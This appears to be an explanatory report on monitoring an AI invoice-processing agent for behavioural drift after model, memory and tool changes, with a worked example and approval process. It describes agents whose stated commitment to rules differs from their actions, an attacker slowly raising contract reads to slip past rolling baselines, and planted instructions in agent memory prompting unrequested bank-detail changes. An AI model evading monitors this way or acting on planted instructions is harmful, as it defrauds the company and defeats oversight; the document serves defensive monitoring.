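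The hash check takes little effort and is worth copying. The sample sizes look too small for rarely used tools, since there is a 61% chance that 500 invoices include no change of bank details. Suspending the agent also stops its work, so if the provider still offers the old model, it's better to keep that running until the new one has passed its tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their scheme on 17 simulated agents with synthetic data, so their results are weak evidence of how often a new model changes an agent's behaviour in practice.

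Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured this directly by swapping three open-weight models in and out of an agent while keeping its role description, memory and rules the same. The agent faced 96 workplace scenarios in 12 regulated fields. In each scenario, it first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an action, and then responded to a challenge to that choice. They ran each scenario five times per model under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs.

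After the challenge, Gemma 4 complied with the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Running the same model twice changed the rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. The gap between Gemma and GLM was clearly larger than that, but the gap between DeepSeek and GLM was not. The 2.5-point gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is doubtful because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and Kang and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

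Asking the agents about their intentions revealed none of this, because all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. The role description and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no measurable effect on the other two, so instructions that made the old model more compliant may have no effect on its replacement.

An overall rate can also hide a problem in one kind of work. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies write down what the model must do, test each category of risk separately and block an update if any category fails. The authors tried this with 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed stable across models, but structured output often changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output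 in an extra layer of data. The study was small and manual, and its thresholds were set by intuition, so it supports testing categories separately more than it supports any particular pass mark.

A company can't skip the reruns by predicting which cases will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found, as its title says, no signal that works across updates. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a set of cases that stays the same and on a fresh set. The comparison can be very simple:

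*D* = requests whose outcome changed ÷ requests tested

For the invoice agent, the outcome might be "paid", "queried" or "sent to a clerk". The operators can read the invoices whose outcomes changed, though a change isn't necessarily a fault. They should also run the old model twice, because some outcomes will differ even with no update.

Until the new model has a long record, the operators can blend its figures with the old ones. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) does something similar for new employees, whose sign-in baselines start close to the average for their role. A person's own record gets a weight of *n* ÷ (*n* + κ), where *n* is the number of events observed and κ sets how quickly the weight grows. Suppose the old model read the contract archive in 13% of tasks, and the new one has done so in 9% of its first 600. With κ at 1,000, the new record has a weight of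 37.5%, and the expected rate is 11.5%. Blending is reasonable for common, harmless calls, but dangerous tools should have rules or human approval instead.

### Models that change without notice

A provider may also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

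Choosing a dated version should prevent this, but may not always. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to study how an evaluating model shapes another agent's preferences. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes the drop to a silent model update, which is plausible, but this is a single case and an outsider can't rule out a change elsewhere in the provider's service.

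The invoice company can guard against both by giving the agent the same 50 sandbox invoices every week, with the same data and an unchanged copy of its notes. If the agent's tool calls then differ more than in earlier weeks, the suppliers are unlikely to be the cause.

### Notes that alter tool calls

An agent's memory can change its behaviour while its model, prompt and tools stay the same. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant personal preferences affect professional work. In one of its 105 scenarios, a user's habit of skimming novels could lead the agent to choose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

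Eight models were tested with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed a bias such as impatience or thrift. Depending on the model, neutral memories worsened 5% to 12% of the critical settings, while biased memories worsened 38% to 83% of them. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share worsened by biased memories from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% worsened by neutral ones.

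These figures are worst cases because Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. The results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also cover only settings within a single tool call, not whether memories affect which tool an agent picks. Changes to settings are hard to catch with a baseline. If the invoice agent noted that a clerk "hates waiting" and began matching invoices less thoroughly, its tool counts would stay the same and the problem would show only in the arguments.

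Replacing the model can also change how useful the agent's notes are. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small models 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. When each model read the other's notes instead of its own, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3. Swapping notes hardly changed accuracy when the models stored facts in a fixed format instead of free text.

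Rewriting inherited notes may not repair them, because the old model may have left out facts the new one needs. Rewriting from the notes alone never recovered 90% of the new model's normal performance in 48 cases, while going back to the original history did so in 34 of 48 in one direction. The invoice company should therefore keep the original traces and have the new model write its own notes from them.

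### Tools that keep their format but change their results

Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of the Model Context Protocol servers it studied had modified 32.5% of their original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Operators who rely on a public registry may miss these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions and found that the registry records changes to a server's description, package and address, but not to the definitions of its tools.

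Even a saved copy of the definition won't reveal a change in what a tool returns. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Tool Behavior Drift*, lists five such changes, and each could affect the invoice agent:

- The purchase-order search ranks recent orders above the best match.
- The ledger starts rounding amounts.
- The extraction service replaces the model it runs on.
- Scheduling a payment now also emails the supplier.
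- A search for "Northgate" returns a different one of the two firms with that name.

The agent may not notice the change either. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that had learned to use a tool before it silently changed succeeded in only 23% of tasks, far fewer than agents with no experience of it. Operators should therefore delete or correct the agent's notes about a tool when it changes.

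The remedy is to send each tool a few fixed requests with known answers. tianpan.co suggests 10 to 50 per tool and advises checking the tool before blaming the model. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated fixed calls for up to 77 days and found seven tools whose results drifted. It excluded another tool because the change came from the measuring computer, which operators could easily mistake for a change in the tool. In a separate test that secretly replaced tools, checking each tool's identity reduced the share of corrupted results from 6.3% to 1.7%.

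Operators shouldn't limit these checks to tools that have changed before. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a registry for 89 days and found that rechecking entries according to their history of change missed too much. The paper studied descriptions, not live results, but the invoice agent has so few tools that checking them all is easy anyway.

### A fixed reference or a rolling one

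Operators can compare the agent with a fixed baseline, which stays as approved, or a rolling one, which covers the most recent weeks. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. For example, if the company's business grows by 3% a month, 200 invoices a day become 285 within a year, and a fixed limit on daily calls will trigger constant false alarms. Regular updates prevent this, and AWS suggests making them weekly or monthly.

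But a rolling baseline can absorb harmful change. Suppose an attacker makes the invoice agent read 1% more contracts each day. The average rises from 26 a day to 26.3, far too little to see when the count normally varies by about five. After 90 days it has grown by a factor of 1.01⁹⁰, or about 2.4, and the agent reads 64 contracts a day. How large the change looks depends on the reference:

| Reference | How far above it the agent is on day 90 |
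|---|---|
| The previous day | 1% |
| Average of the previous 7 days | 4% |
| Average of the previous 30 days | 16% |
| Average of the previous 90 days | 52% |
| Baseline fixed at the start | 145% |

This is why Sharif's draft requires operators to compare behaviour with both the 24-hour and the 90-day baselines. But if the 90-day window also moves forward, reads that grow by only 0.3% a day can almost triple within a year while the two baselines stay close to each other.

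The invoice company should therefore also keep the last approved baseline as a fixed reference. To avoid constant alarms, it can compare shares, such as contract reads per disputed invoice, with the fixed baseline and volumes with the rolling one. Automatic updates could move the rolling figures up to a limit, say 20% from the approved value for any share, beyond which a person has to review the change. A share that grew by 1% a day would pass the limit on day 19.

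*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* adds the useful rule that flagged events should stay out of the rolling baseline until somebody has resolved them, and that the harmless ones should then be returned. The second step is as important as the first, because if nobody works through the backlog, each update omits the agent's unusual but legitimate work, the limits tighten, and false alarms increase. The rule does not address changes too slow to trigger an alarm, which is another reason to keep the fixed reference.

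### Legitimate change, fault or compromise

When an alarm goes off, operators first have to prevent further damage. If the action is irreversible, they should pause it before looking for the cause. They can then work through three questions.

Sharif's draft requires a signed event for every deployment and treats an abrupt shift in behaviour without one as a warning. But a recorded change shortly before a shift doesn't necessarily explain it. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, gives the example of an agent that starts using a new access role two hours after its owners revised its prompt. A new prompt may explain a different order of tool calls, but it doesn't normally require new access. Hirschberg also asks whether the agent's other behaviour has stayed the same and whether its use of computing resources is within the usual range.

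The tools and task types affected by a change in the agent's behaviour can help identify its cause. A fault in one tool should affect only the tasks that use it, while a new model is more likely to affect many types of task. A change that involves a single supplier looks more like the result of an attack or an odd invoice.

Operators can compare similar agents to help explain a change in behaviour. If ten copies of an agent shift on the same day, they probably share a cause, such as a model update. The shared cause could still be harmful, because one compromised tool can affect all ten. If only one copy shifts, the operators should look at its memory, data and credentials. A company with a single agent can instead rerun the same tasks on the previous configuration.

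The answers lead to one of these responses:

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded change explains it, and earlier tests showed the same effect | Legitimate change | Accept it and renew that part of the baseline |
| The tasks have changed, but the agent treats each type as before | Legitimate change | Update the task mix |
| One tool's fixed requests return new answers | Fault or unannounced change in the tool | Restrict the tool and contact its owner |
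| Fixed tasks produce new behaviour, although the tools are unchanged | Silent model change | Roll back, or test it as a new model |
| A new recipient, credential or destination that no recorded change explains | Possible compromise | Revoke access, preserve the logs and investigate |

Rolling back the model and prompt doesn't undo payments the agent has made. It also leaves the notes in the agent's memory in place, including any an attacker planted, so the company needs dated copies of that memory as well.

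### The invoice agent after two changes

Suppose the company wants to move the hold tool from testing into production and also replace the model. It should make these changes separately. If it made both on the same day and payments fell by 5%, the operators couldn't easily tell which change was responsible.

The hold tool comes first and becomes the thirteenth entry in the inventory. The tests suggested that the agent would use it in 5.1% of tasks, or about ten times a day, so the operators should see 39 uses in about four working days. They expect to see a new transition from matching an invoice to holding it, and scheduled payments to fall by up to the number of holds. The figures for extraction and changes of bank details stay valid. Since a dispute can last ten working days, the company waits three weeks to see how the holds end.

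The company then tests the new model on 1,000 past invoices in the sandbox. Two runs of the old model produce different outcomes for 20 invoices, while the old and new models differ on 50. A clerk reads the 50 and finds 40 harmless differences and ten foreign invoices that the new model paid without checking the currency. The company corrects the instructions and repeats the whole test, because a correction can cause new errors elsewhere. It also adds 200 recent invoices that nobody used in writing the correction, and replays the 50 past changes of bank details.

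Once the new model is live, a clerk approves payments, refunds, accruals and changes to bank details for 21 working days. That period covers 4,200 tasks and a month-end. The operators can use this shorter window instead of restarting the full one because the hand-written rules still apply and the replays have already exercised the rarest tool.

Three deviations appear in the first three days:

1. The agent reads the contract archive in 54 of 600 tasks, where the old baseline predicts 78. The new model did the same in the sandbox, and the clerk found no harm in it. The operators **accept** the change and renew that figure.
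2. Nine of 30 foreign invoices fail to match their purchase orders, instead of the usual one or two. The old model fails on the same nine, and a fixed request to the purchase-order database now returns amounts without decimals. The company **restricts** the agent to domestic invoices until the database's owner fixes the fault.
3. The agent proposes new bank details for a supplier, but the mailbox contains no request. Neither recorded change explains this. The clerk refuses, and the company revokes the agent's access to the supplier register, stops its payments and searches recent documents and the agent's notes for planted instructions. If it finds any in the notes, it **rolls back** the memory to a clean copy.

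A team that blamed everything on the new model would have dismissed the second and third as teething troubles.

### Who approves the new baseline

The manager responsible for the agent's work and someone from security should approve a new baseline together, after the owner of each changed tool has confirmed the part that covers that tool. The developers can prepare the baseline but shouldn't approve it alone, because they have an interest in declaring their own change harmless. The agent or another model shouldn't approve it alone either. For the invoice agent, the approvers would be the head of accounts and a security officer.

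They need to read traces as well as charts. Narayanan and Nagaraj require people to mark at least 10% of the baseline's traces as acceptable. For the 4,200 new tasks, that is 420 traces, or about 14 hours' work at two minutes each. The company would get more from those hours by reading the traces of every refund and change of bank details, then choosing the rest at random from each type of invoice.

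The record should contain:

- the versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions and memory
- the dates observed and the number of tasks of each type
- any traces left out, and why
- the alarm limits and the results of testing them
- each difference from the previous baseline, with its explanation
- who approved it, and when it expires

Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend keeping an agent's logs for as long as the institution keeps its other model records, typically seven years. A company that isn't required to keep records that long could delete full traces sooner, since they contain suppliers' data, but it should keep every old baseline. Approvers should compare each new baseline with last year's as well as with the one it replaces, because changes that are each reasonable can add up. If they accept a 20% rise in contract reads every quarter, the rate will double within a year.
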